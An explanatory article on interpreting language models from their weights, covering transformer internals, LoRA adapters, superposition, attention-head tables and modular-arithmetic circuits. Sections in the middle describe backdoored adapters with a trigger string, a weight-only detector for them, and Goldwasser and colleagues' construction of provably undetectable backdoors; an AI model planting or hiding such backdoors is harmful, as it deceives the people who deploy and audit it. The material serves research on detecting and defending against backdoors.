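# Interpreting large language models from their weights: direct inspection, attribution methods and low-rank edits

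## What are a model's weights, and what would count as interpreting them?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary) and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a reply, the program picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Most current models share a general design, the transformer, which determines which operations happen and in what order. What a particular model has learned is stored in its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that those operations multiply and add. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them to improve the model's predictions on a huge body of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights.

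Nobody chooses the individual weights, and the model works whether or not anyone knows what they do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the trained model to find out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The comparison fits because the weights and the model's design together specify the whole computation. Unlike with a compiled program, though, nobody ever wrote source code for what the weights do.

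### One token's path through a transformer

To process the last token of the prompt "The capital of France is", the model first looks up "is" in the embedding matrix, W_E, which holds one vector (a list of d numbers) for each entry in the vocabulary. In GPT-3, d is 12,288. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every later part of the model "reads" from and "writes" to. A part reads by multiplying the vector by one of its matrices, and writes by adding its result back in.

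The vector then goes through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3, and each layer has two stages. In the first, attention heads move information between positions. Each head has four matrices. The query matrix W_Q turns the current vector at "is" into a query, and the key matrix W_K turns the vector at each position so far into a key. The dot product of the query with a key (the sum of the products of matching entries) gives that position a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive shares that sum to one. The value matrix W_V turns each position's vector into a value. The head averages the values according to the shares, multiplies the average by its output matrix W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at "is". If "France" has most of the share, most of what the head adds is what W_V and W_O extract from the vector at "France".

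Elhage and colleagues point out that a head therefore does two separable things. W_Q and W_K determine which positions information comes from, while W_V and W_O determine what information moves. Heads in the same layer work independently, and their outputs are added together.

The second stage is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which handles each position on its own. Each of its neurons has a vector of input weights and a vector of output weights. The neuron takes the dot product of its input weights with the residual vector and applies a nonlinear function to the result. The simplest such function replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron then multiplies its output vector by the function's output and adds it to the stream. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, or 49,152 in GPT-3.

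*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) puts the whole layer in one line. If h is the vector at a given position and l numbers the layers, then

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where a is the combined output of the attention heads and f the output of the MLP. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the vector at "is" into one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry, and a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A well-trained model gives "Paris" a high one. (The equation leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each stage reads it.)

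So the final vector is the token's embedding plus everything that the heads and neurons added along the way. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) concludes from this that the residual stream is the only channel through which parts in different layers, or at different positions, can affect one another. This makes the stream an obvious place to look. Although the contributions add up, the model is not linear, because each contribution depends on earlier ones through softmax and the neurons' nonlinear function. Doubling an early contribution therefore doesn't necessarily double any later one.

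### Weights and activations

All the matrices above hold weights, which are set during training and then stay the same for every prompt. The queries, keys, shares, neuron outputs and residual vectors are activations, which the model computes anew for each prompt. Changing "France" to "Italy" in the prompt changes the activations from that position onwards but leaves the weights as they were.

A pattern in the activations is a fact about the inputs that somebody ran. The weights govern the model's response to all inputs, including those nobody thought to try, so they appeal to anyone searching for a hidden fault. But it is hard to tell from a matrix alone which vectors it will multiply in use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with 29 authors from across the field, concedes that researchers have mostly studied activations and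 paid little attention to how the weights produce them.

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents, often as a direction in activation space. If "this text concerns France" is a feature, the residual vector extends far along a particular direction when the text concerns France, and hardly at all otherwise. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things rather than to a single feature, perhaps because the model stores more features than it has dimensions (the superposition hypothesis). A circuit is a set of parts and the connections between them that together carry out a task, such as recalling a capital city.

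Researchers often use ablation to test whether a part belongs to a circuit. They remove or neutralise the part, for instance by replacing a head's output with zeros or with its average over many prompts, and see what changes. If removing a head makes "Paris" much less probable but leaves the model's grammar intact, that head is a good candidate for the capital-city circuit. In activation patching, a less disruptive variant, they insert an activation from the Italy prompt into the France run and check whether the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome. Sharkey and colleagues note that this reveals only the parts that matter for the difference between the two prompts. It misses parts that establish what the prompts share, such as that the answer is a city.

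Ablation can make a part of a model seem more or less important than it is. Removing a part puts the model in conditions that never occurred in training, so it may fail for reasons that have little to do with what the part does. Some models also contain backup parts that take over when the usual one is removed, which makes the usual one seem unimportant. Attribution methods, which assign shares of an output to inputs or internal parts, are often used to approximate such experiments with less computation.

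### Rank, outer products and LoRA

Rank measures how simple a change to a weight matrix is. The outer product of two vectors, u and v, is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of u times the j-th entry of v. If u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 5), the rows are (3, 5) and (6, 10), both multiples of v. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it. A 4096 by 4096 matrix can have any rank up to 4096, and the weight matrices of trained networks typically have the highest rank possible.

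Adding the outer product of two vectors u and v to a weight matrix W changes the output for an input x from Wx to Wx + u(v·x). This rank-one change adds u in proportion to the component of x along v, so the output for an input orthogonal to v stays the same. The two vectors therefore specify exactly which input direction triggers the change and which direction is added to the output. Working out what those directions mean in the rest of the model is a separate and harder problem.

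The most common use of low-rank changes is in fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the original matrix W and training only a low-rank addition to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, so the product BA has the same shape as W but a rank of at most r. The constant α sets the strength of the addition, and dividing it by r reduces the need to readjust the training settings when one tries a different rank. Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model starts out identical to the original. After training, one can add the scaled product to W, so that the adapter adds no computation time in use, and subtract it later to recover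 the original model.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. A rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, with 4096 × 8 = 32,768 in each of B and A, which is 1/256 of the original, or about 0.4%. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues adapted only the query and value matrices, at rank 4, and the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They report that a rank of one or two was enough there, though their tasks were fairly narrow, such as turning questions into database queries, and they never adapted the MLP weights.

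An adapter with few weights can still change a model's residual stream substantially. Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, trained adapters of four different ranks on Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9.24 billion weights and 42 layers. The rank-4 adapter had 4,472,832 weights, 0.048% of the model's total. It shifted the residual stream by an average length of 18 at layer 5 and 321 at layer 38. A rank-32 adapter, with eight times as many weights, produced only a slightly larger shift at layer 38, of 331. Rank limits how many directions a change to one matrix can use, but not how large the change is along them.

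Prasanth K's paper equates the shift in the residual stream with BAx, which is right for the output of a single matrix. By layer 38, the shift also includes the changes that earlier shifts caused in the outputs of later layers, and it varies with the input. So even a fully known, low-rank change to the weights has effects that one cannot determine just by inspecting B and A.

### Four tests of understanding

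Sharkey and colleagues say that a person understands a network's decision-making if knowing its mechanisms lets that person predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal. The goals they list include monitoring a system for signs of dangerous behaviour, editing its weights to change what it does, predicting how it will act in new situations, and extracting knowledge that the model has and people lack. They describe the general steps of reverse engineering: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. They add that researchers in the field have too often skipped the last step and treated hypotheses as conclusions.

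People mean different things when they claim to have interpreted a model, so it helps to separate four tests, from weakest to strongest.

1. Recognition: given two models, can the method pick out the one that somebody has tampered with?
2. Explanation: can it identify the parts responsible for a behaviour and the steps by which they produce it?
3. Prediction: does the explanation forecast what the model will do on new inputs, which played no role in forming it?
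4. Correction: can someone use the explanation to remove a fault and leave the rest of the model's behaviour as it was?

Recognition requires only a measurable difference. A checksum, the short code that software distributors publish so users can verify a download, will reveal any change to a known file of weights, but nobody would call that an interpretation.

Explanations are more informative but also easy to produce. A common way to explain a feature is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Sharkey and colleagues warn that this often yields a plausible story even for an arbitrarily chosen direction. The prediction test is meant to catch such stories, and passing it requires more than matching a model's average performance on a task. According to their review, a circuit can do that quite well and still be a poor guide to what the model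 does on any single example.

Ordinary fine-tuning often repairs faults that nobody understands, so a successful repair by itself is little evidence that anyone has interpreted the weights. Correction belongs at the top of the order only when the explanation determined which weights to change and the repair works at least as well as ordinary methods would have. Sharkey and colleagues likewise reserve their highest standard for fair comparisons with rival methods on real tasks that the researchers did not hand-pick, and they found such comparisons uncommon.

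### A detector that recognises but does not predict

Work on backdoors shows how much the first and third tests can differ. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. People share LoRA adapters freely on sites such as Hugging Face, so an attacker can publish one that behaves normally unless the input contains, say, the string "cf", which makes the model output "HACKED". Whoever downloads the adapter does not know the trigger and is unlikely to find it by trying prompts.

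Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, look for such adapters without running the model at all. Their method relies on the fact that any matrix is a sum of outer products at right angles to each other, each with a strength known as a singular value. For the adapter's change to each of the four attention matrices in one layer, they compute five statistics:

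- the largest singular value;
- the overall size of the change;
- the share of the largest singular value in the sum of them all;
- how evenly the singular values are spread (their entropy);
- how far extreme entries dominate the matrix (its kurtosis).

This gives 20 numbers per adapter. A simple classifier, trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then uses them to label an adapter as clean or poisoned. The rationale is that a backdoor links one trigger to one response, so it tends to concentrate the weight change in few directions.

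The team repeated the procedure for three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each model, the classifier correctly sorted 50 new clean adapters and 50 new poisoned ones. This is a clear pass on recognition, with some reservations. With only 50 clean adapters tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 6%, which would be a nuisance on a site with many thousands of adapters. The classifier also needs labelled examples for every new model family, and the team assumed that the attacker would not try to evade it.

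The detector fails at prediction. When it flags an adapter, the user can't learn from its 20 numbers which input triggers the backdoor or what the model will then do. It also explains little, because the most informative statistic differed between model families: kurtosis for Llama, entropy for Gemma, and the share of the largest singular value for Qwen.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tried to read more from the Llama adapters. They converted the strongest direction in the change to the output matrix into vocabulary tokens and recorded where a "HACK"-family token ranked in the top 20, using 21 if there was none. The average rank was 21 for clean adapters, 4.75 for adapters trained on 5% poisoned data, and 9.59 at 3%. At 1% it was 20.35, so the token was almost always absent, although the classifier caught every poisoned adapter in its test set, including those with 1% poison. Even in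 the strong cases, the team knew which word to look for because they had planted it, and the probe tested only for the response, so it did not reveal the trigger.

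## Why are billions of weights hard to read directly?

Anyone with a copy of an open model can print all of its weights. The detector for poisoned adapters showed that weights can be useful even to people who can't interpret them. Explaining a model from its weights is much harder, only partly because there are so many.

### Scale

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) counted the tokens needed to print the 13,586 weights of a network that plays Atari games. The count used the tokenizer of Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model. Printed to three decimals, the weights took 4.63 tokens each. Writing them as whole thousandths (125 instead of 0.125) reduced this to 2.63, and writing them as whole hundredths reduced it to 2.61.

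A model with 8 billion weights comes to about 21 billion tokens at 2.61 tokens per weight, or 37 billion at 4.63. At the $4 per million input tokens that Kundu paid, feeding in the shorter version once would cost about $84,000, and a model that accepts a million tokens at a time would need it split into some 21,000 pieces. An accurate printout would probably be even longer, because a matrix that adds up thousands of inputs tends to have small entries, typically around 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016 for 4,096 inputs, and rounding those to hundredths destroys most of the detail.

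Although a program can easily go through 8 billion numbers, most of what we want to know is in combinations of weights. GPT-3 has 96 layers of 49,152 neurons, or about 4.7 million in all. How strongly one neuron directly affects another in a later layer depends on the dot product of the first neuron's output vector and the second's input vector, which is a sum of 12,288 products. There are about 11 trillion such pairs, more than 60 times the number of weights, and the file doesn't store the connection strength of any pair as a single number.

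### Different weights, same model

The neurons in an MLP layer have no natural order. Swapping two of them, along with their input and output weights, does not change the vector the layer adds to the residual stream, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The number of ways to order 49,152 neurons has more than 200,000 digits, and each ordering gives a different file for the same model. Kundu used this as a control when asking Claude to read small networks, since shuffling a network's hidden neurons should not change the answer.

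Reordering only changes which neuron has which number, so a careful reader can cope with it. In attention heads, even the individual weights lose their meaning. A head multiplies vectors by W_V, averages the results over positions, and multiplies the average by W_O. Now take any invertible matrix M, meaning one whose effect another matrix M⁻¹ undoes, and replace W_V with M W_V and W_O with W_O M⁻¹. The head then computes

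W_O M⁻¹ M W_V = W_O W_V

exactly as before. (The averaging in between doesn't interfere, since averaging vectors and then multiplying by M gives the same result as doing it the other way round.)

For example, suppose a tiny head has two-dimensional vectors, and W_V and W_O both have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so they leave every vector as it is. If M has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The new W_V is M and the new W_O is M⁻¹, so entries that were 0 are now 1 or −1, but the head still leaves every vector as it is. In GPT-3 the value vectors have 128 entries, so M has 16,384 adjustable entries for each of the model's 9,216 heads. The two matrices of a LoRA adapter can be changed in the same way without changing their product BA, so only the product has a fixed meaning.

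Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, make a similar point about word embeddings. If you apply a random invertible matrix to the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that follow, you get an identical model with completely different coordinates. They call such coordinates a non-privileged basis. (In a full transformer, the normalisation step largely restricts the choice to rotations, of which there are still infinitely many.) Neurons form a privileged basis, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately and mixing them would change the result. It therefore at least makes sense to ask what a single neuron does, but not what the 517th entry of the residual stream does, unless something else in the model singles that entry out.

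Anyone reading weights should therefore use quantities that these changes don't affect, such as the product W_O W_V or the dot product between two neurons' vectors. Rotating the residual stream leaves singular values the same but can change kurtosis, the most informative statistic for spotting poisoned Llama adapters. Kurtosis could still work for those adapters because all adapters for a given model share its coordinates.

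### Superposition and interference weights

Overlapping features are a problem even for someone who has chosen the right quantities. Elhage and colleagues studied this with very small networks that compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then try to recover the list. The network computes

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where x records how strongly each feature is present, each column of W is the direction that stands for one feature, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The product Wx is the compressed version, and multiplying it by Wᵀ (W with rows and columns exchanged) takes its dot product with each feature's direction in turn.

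Take three features and two dimensions, with the directions at 120 degrees to one another:

- w₁ = (1, 0)
- w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)
- w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. If only feature 1 is present, the compressed vector is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU removes the two false readings and the network recovers the list perfectly, even with all the offsets at zero. With more features present, it does worse:

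| Features present, each at strength 1 | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features occur together, each comes out at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel completely. So the arrangement works well only if features are rare. If each one is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, then when feature 1 occurs, it is alone about 90% of the time. If each is present 50% of the time, that falls to 25%.

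The offsets become useful when the overlap is positive. Five directions spaced evenly around a circle are 72 degrees apart, so a unit input along one produces a false reading of about +0.31 on each neighbour, which ReLU would let through. An offset of −0.31 removes the false reading but also weakens the true one, so the network needs longer vectors to compensate.

Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks do behave this way. Given 5 dimensions to store 20 features, a network without ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with ReLU did the same when features were common, but it stored more of them as the team made them rarer, at first as pairs pointing in opposite directions. However, the team built the data to have rare features, and they say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

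Suppose a later neuron detects feature 1, and so has w₁ as its input weights. Its connections to the three features are then 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative connections do nothing useful, though someone who calculated them might conclude that features 2 and 3 are there to suppress the neuron. When feature 2 occurs alone, the neuron outputs zero, as it would with no connection, and when features 1 and 2 occur together, the connection only makes the neuron less accurate. Researchers call such connections interference weights. They exist because three directions don't fit into two dimensions without overlapping.

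In a large model, each overlap can be tiny. Two random directions in GPT-3's 12,288-dimensional residual stream have a typical dot product of 1/√12,288, or about 0.009. If 100 features with random directions are present at once, their combined interference with a given neuron is typically around 0.09, which is small enough to ignore. But if the model stores a million features, the neuron has a million nonzero connections, and only a few may matter. A real connection of strength 0.01 would be impossible to pick out by size. This is one reason some researchers train models with mostly zero weights.

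Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. In a layer with two neurons, two features could each lie at 45 degrees to both neurons, so that each neuron responds to both features even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. A rotation would then separate the features, which is impossible when there are more features than dimensions. A neuron can also seem to have unrelated meanings because the person looking at it doesn't know the concept that connects them.

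### The same weights, different inputs

Weights alone also don't determine how often a connection is used. A ReLU neuron adds nothing to the residual stream when it is inactive, however large its output weights are. Two neurons can have a strong connection and never be active on the same text. Likewise, what a head's W_O W_V would extract from "France" matters only when the head attends to that word.

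The direction a matrix amplifies most can contribute little to its output if real inputs have only a small component along that direction. Suppose a matrix multiplies one input direction by 10 and another by 1, and that real inputs typically have a component of 0.01 along the first and 1 along the second. The contributions are 0.1 and 1, so the direction amplified ten times as much contributes a tenth as much to the output.

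Interference makes the weights even harder to read, because whether an overlap between two features does harm depends on how often they occur together. That frequency depends on the text the model processes, and the weights don't record it directly. The training data would help, but developers often keep it secret, and even they can't be sure what users will type. So researchers who use only the weights have to guess which inputs are likely, or start from something whose meaning is already known, such as the vocabulary tokens.

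### Several parts can do the same job

A thorough search by ablation takes many experiments because a model can have backup parts. If either of two groups of neurons is enough to make the model refuse a dangerous request, the model will keep refusing until both are removed. Testing a thousand parts one at a time takes a thousand experiments, but testing every pair takes about half a million.

Redundancy also makes weights hard to read. One neuron that adds a vector with strength 1 has the same effect as two that always fire together and add it with strengths 1.5 and −0.5. Read on its own, the −0.5 neuron appears to oppose the behaviour that the pair produces. The neurons responsible for a behaviour can also change. According to the subtitle of *Representational drift in a code model* (2026), the model's behaviour settles but the set of neurons that carry it does not. Finding one mechanism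 in the weights therefore doesn't show that it is the only one, which matters when someone needs to be sure that a model lacks some ability.

### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

The obstacles so far are practical, and better tools might reduce them, but another obstacle is provable. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that trains a classifier for a client and secretly keeps the ability to change its answers.

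They show that the company can do this to any classifier if the client can run it but cannot look inside. The company adds a check for a digital signature, a string that is easy to verify but infeasible to produce without a secret key. If part of an input is a valid signature for the rest, the classifier gives whatever answer the company wants, and otherwise it works as before. The client would in effect have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two versions differ. But a client with access to the weights might well notice the extra check.

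For certain simpler models, the team proves that even a client with all the weights and the training data cannot find the backdoor. Their main case is a method called random Fourier features. The classifier has a single hidden layer, and each unit in it computes

cos(2π(g·x + b))

where x is the input. The trainer draws the vector g from a normal distribution and the number b evenly from between 0 and 1, and never adjusts them afterwards. Training only sets the weights that combine the units into a score, whose sign determines the answer. In outline, a dishonest trainer chooses a secret vector s and draws every g so that g·s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts each cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. The score reverses too, and so does the answer.

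Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish these vectors from honest ones noticeably better than by guessing. The proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. Cryptographers have good reason to believe this, because an efficient algorithm for it would also solve lattice problems used in modern encryption. The team gives a similar proof for a ReLU network with one hidden layer of random weights, assuming that the statistical problem of sparse principal component analysis is hard.

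These results rule out a scanner that can certify any model from any source as free of backdoors. Their implications for ordinary training are much weaker. The undetectable models depend on someone hiding a secret in random weights that training never changes, whereas training a transformer normally adjusts every layer. Nobody chooses weights to hide an accidental fault, such as a habit of flattering users. Such a fault may still be very hard to find, but this theorem gives no reason to think that finding it is impossible. It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. For example, a client who drew the vectors g personally would defeat the construction without knowing whether the trainer was dishonest.

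### Do neurons already have one job each?

Superposition has lately been the most disputed obstacle. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a current consensus that researchers have to move beyond single neurons and find a larger set of sparse features. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, rejected this view in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped to establish it by co-authoring influential work on image models in 2020, and later through an OpenAI project to explain neurons automatically.

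Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron in such a model can produce large positive or large negative outputs, and the two signs may go with different inputs, so the audits count each sign separately, as a "pole". According to the IBTimes UK article *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, roughly 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata also reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights and has promised the details in a companion paper.

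Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" instead of superposition. On this account, a neuron starts with one pattern and acquires related ones during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last steps would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings. Another neuron fired on "pr" and on strings in Base64, a way of encoding data as text. When Cammarata decoded the strings, he found "pr" words in them too.

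His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from Google. Researchers had long cited the neuron as an arbitrary mixture because it responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. According to *AI models may not be so opaque after all* in the Hindustan Times, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases support his view, since an explanation devised only to fit cats and cars would be unlikely to fit them too. *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, on the news aggregator Head Topics, adds that his revision of 30 October makes clear that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

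All these examples rest on the text or images that make a neuron fire, so they are evidence from activations. The audit figures also appear to concern what neurons respond to, which is different from working out a neuron's job from its weights.

Many readers compared the 90% with a result from 2023, when the OpenAI project had GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Only 5,203 of them, or 1.7%, had an explanation that captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity. The two figures come from different models, one audit counts poles and the other whole neurons, and Cammarata had far better AI tools. More importantly, the OpenAI project tested whether an explanation could predict how active a neuron would be, while Cammarata asks whether a neuron has one main job, allowing for small offshoots and some use of weak activations. A neuron could easily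 pass his test with an explanation that accounts for only 40% of the variation in its activity, which would have failed the earlier test.

He has also gone back to GPT-2 XL itself, and the Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The rise from 1.7% therefore can't be due to a difference between models, and sampling error would move the 70% figure by only about four percentage points either way. But the test also changed, so it is impossible to say how much of the rise reflects better explanations and how much reflects a more lenient standard.

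Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to the standard. According to IBTimes UK, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and said that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to him. Whether "do it yourself" counts as a second meaning of the "iy" neuron or an offshoot of the first, anyone who wants to predict when the neuron fires has to know about it. Nanda also thinks that even if people understand some of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron with a harmless main function could still contribute to something dangerous in combination with others.

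People can often find a plausible interpretation even for a random direction, so the 90% would be easier to judge if we knew what share of random directions the same auditors would say have one main function.

Independent evidence supports taking neurons more seriously. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that MLP neurons are just as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a much larger set. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour. Researchers can therefore do useful work with neurons as they are, though these results don't establish that each neuron has a single meaning.

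Even if Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron, interference weights remain. GPT-3's 4.7 million neurons all write to a residual stream with 12,288 dimensions, so their output vectors have to overlap, however clear each neuron's function is. Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition can occur in places without neurons, such as word embeddings, and the residual stream is another such place. Clear neurons would let a reader of the weights reliably name what is being connected, but the reader would still have to find out which of the 11 trillion connections between neurons serve a function.

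## What have researchers worked out from weights alone?

The most successful attempts to interpret weights start from the vocabulary, because the meanings of tokens are already known. Multiplying the embedding matrix W_E, the unembedding matrix W_U and the matrices between them gives a table whose rows and columns both correspond to tokens. This table doesn't depend on the model's arbitrary internal coordinates, which cancel out in the multiplication.

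### Attention heads as tables of tokens

Elhage and colleagues did this in their 2021 paper for transformers with one or two layers and no MLPs. In a one-layer model of this kind, a token can affect the prediction by two routes. The direct route, W_U W_E, is a table of which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The other route goes through an attention head, and it gives two tables:

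- The query-key (QK) table, W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E, holds the attention score for every pair of a current token and an earlier one.
- The output-value (OV) table, W_U W_O W_V W_E, holds the amount by which attending to a token raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token.

Suppose the whole vocabulary is "Ann", "Bob" and "met", and that their embeddings are the three directions at 120 degrees from the superposition example, with "Ann" at (1, 0). The unembedding uses the same vectors. The head's W_V has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its W_O has rows (2, −2) and (−2, 4). Nothing about these numbers suggests what the head is for. But if it attends to "Ann", W_V turns (1, 0) into (2, 1), W_O turns that into (2, 0), and the dot products with the three token directions are 2, −1 and −1. The full OV table is:

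| Attended token | Change to "Ann" | Change to "Bob" | Change to "met" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Bob | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| met | −1 | −1 | 2 |

The diagonal entries are all positive, so this is a copying head: every token makes itself more likely to come next. If W_O W_V had also rotated each vector by 120 degrees, "Ann" would have made "Bob" more likely instead, and every diagonal entry would have been −1.

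With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, an OV table has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarized it using its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A positive eigenvalue of the OV table therefore means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. In the example, the eigenvalues are 3, 3 and 0, which add up to 6, as do the diagonal entries (the two sums are equal for any matrix). Random matrices have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model had mostly positive eigenvalues, as expected of heads that copy. The measure isn't conclusive, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens less likely to repeat.

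Large entries in the QK and OV tables together give patterns of three tokens, such as "keep … in mind". The QK table relates "keep" to the current token and the OV table relates "keep" to the next one, but neither relates the current token to the next. So a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the tables of their models.

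The team calculated all this from the weights alone, but interpreting the tables took outside knowledge. For example, the pattern "Israel … K", followed by "nes", makes sense only to someone who has heard of the Knesset. The team also left out the normalisation step. They compare the result to understanding a large database, where a person can fully understand how it works without being able to keep its contents in mind.

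### Heads that work in pairs

With two layers, a later head can build its query, key or value from what an earlier head added to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues call this composition, and the best-known case is the induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Given "Ann met Bob. Ann", it predicts "met", in three steps:

1. At "met", a first-layer head attends to the token just before it and adds a vector that stands for "Ann".
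2. At the second "Ann", the second-layer head forms a query from "Ann". Its key matrix picks up the vector from step 1, so the position of "met" gets a high score.
3. The second-layer head copies "met" to the output.

Each step leaves a trace in the weights. In models that add a separate vector for each position, multiplying W_Q and W_K by those vectors shows whether the first head prefers the previous position. The second head's OV table should have a positive diagonal, since it copies. The third check needs both heads. If H is the first head's product W_O W_V, and W_Q and W_K belong to the second head, then

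W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K H W_E

is a table of attention scores between the current token and a position that *follows* a given token. A positive diagonal means that the second head looks for positions that come after an earlier copy of the current token. Since this holds for tokens in general, the pair can continue a sequence that never occurred in training, which no fixed table of three-token patterns can do.

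Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. The method soon becomes laborious for larger models. GPT-3 has about 42 million pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair can compose in three ways. There are also MLPs between the attention layers, and the team says it had much less success understanding those. The tables show only what a pair of heads can do, so one has to run the model to find out how much the pair contributes on real text.

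### A network that does clock arithmetic

Researchers have come closest to fully explaining a trained network on an arithmetic task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that add two numbers modulo a prime such as 113, which means the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Clock arithmetic works the same way with 12, so 9 + 5 = 2.

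The network places the numbers around a circle, much like the hours on a clock. For a frequency k, the embedding of the number a contains

cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113)

and the embedding of b is built in the same way. The identity cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, along with a similar one for sines, then allows the network to add the angles by multiplying and subtracting these numbers. Each possible answer c gets a logit proportional to

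cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which is largest when c is correct.

A single frequency leaves almost no margin for error. With k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. If the network adds the scores for k = 1 and k = 40, the correct answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer about 1.91, which widens the gap from 0.0015 to 0.089. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the networks Nanda and colleagues analysed used between three and eight frequencies.

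Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the weights, but they also checked the activations and ran ablations on individual frequencies. These networks first memorise their training examples and only much later, and rather suddenly, begin to answer new ones correctly, which researchers call grokking. By tracking the waves during training, the team showed that the general method had grown gradually before the sudden improvement, which came as the network discarded the memorised answers.

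Several features of this network and its task made the analysis possible, and language models lack them. The network has one task and only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so it is clear which inputs matter. The task also suits a known mathematical tool, the Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves.

Work on modular multiplication shows that whether weights are readable can depend on the coordinates used. Researchers who applied the same Fourier transform to networks that multiply found every frequency present and no readable pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of transform. It uses coordinates that nobody had tried, replacing each number with the exponent that produces it from a fixed base, so that multiplying numbers becomes adding exponents. Modulo 7, with base 3, the number 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is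 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. With a Fourier transform on the exponents, the embedding again consists of a few clear waves.

Even for addition, an explanation of how one network works may not apply to another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* cites earlier work in which different training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums.

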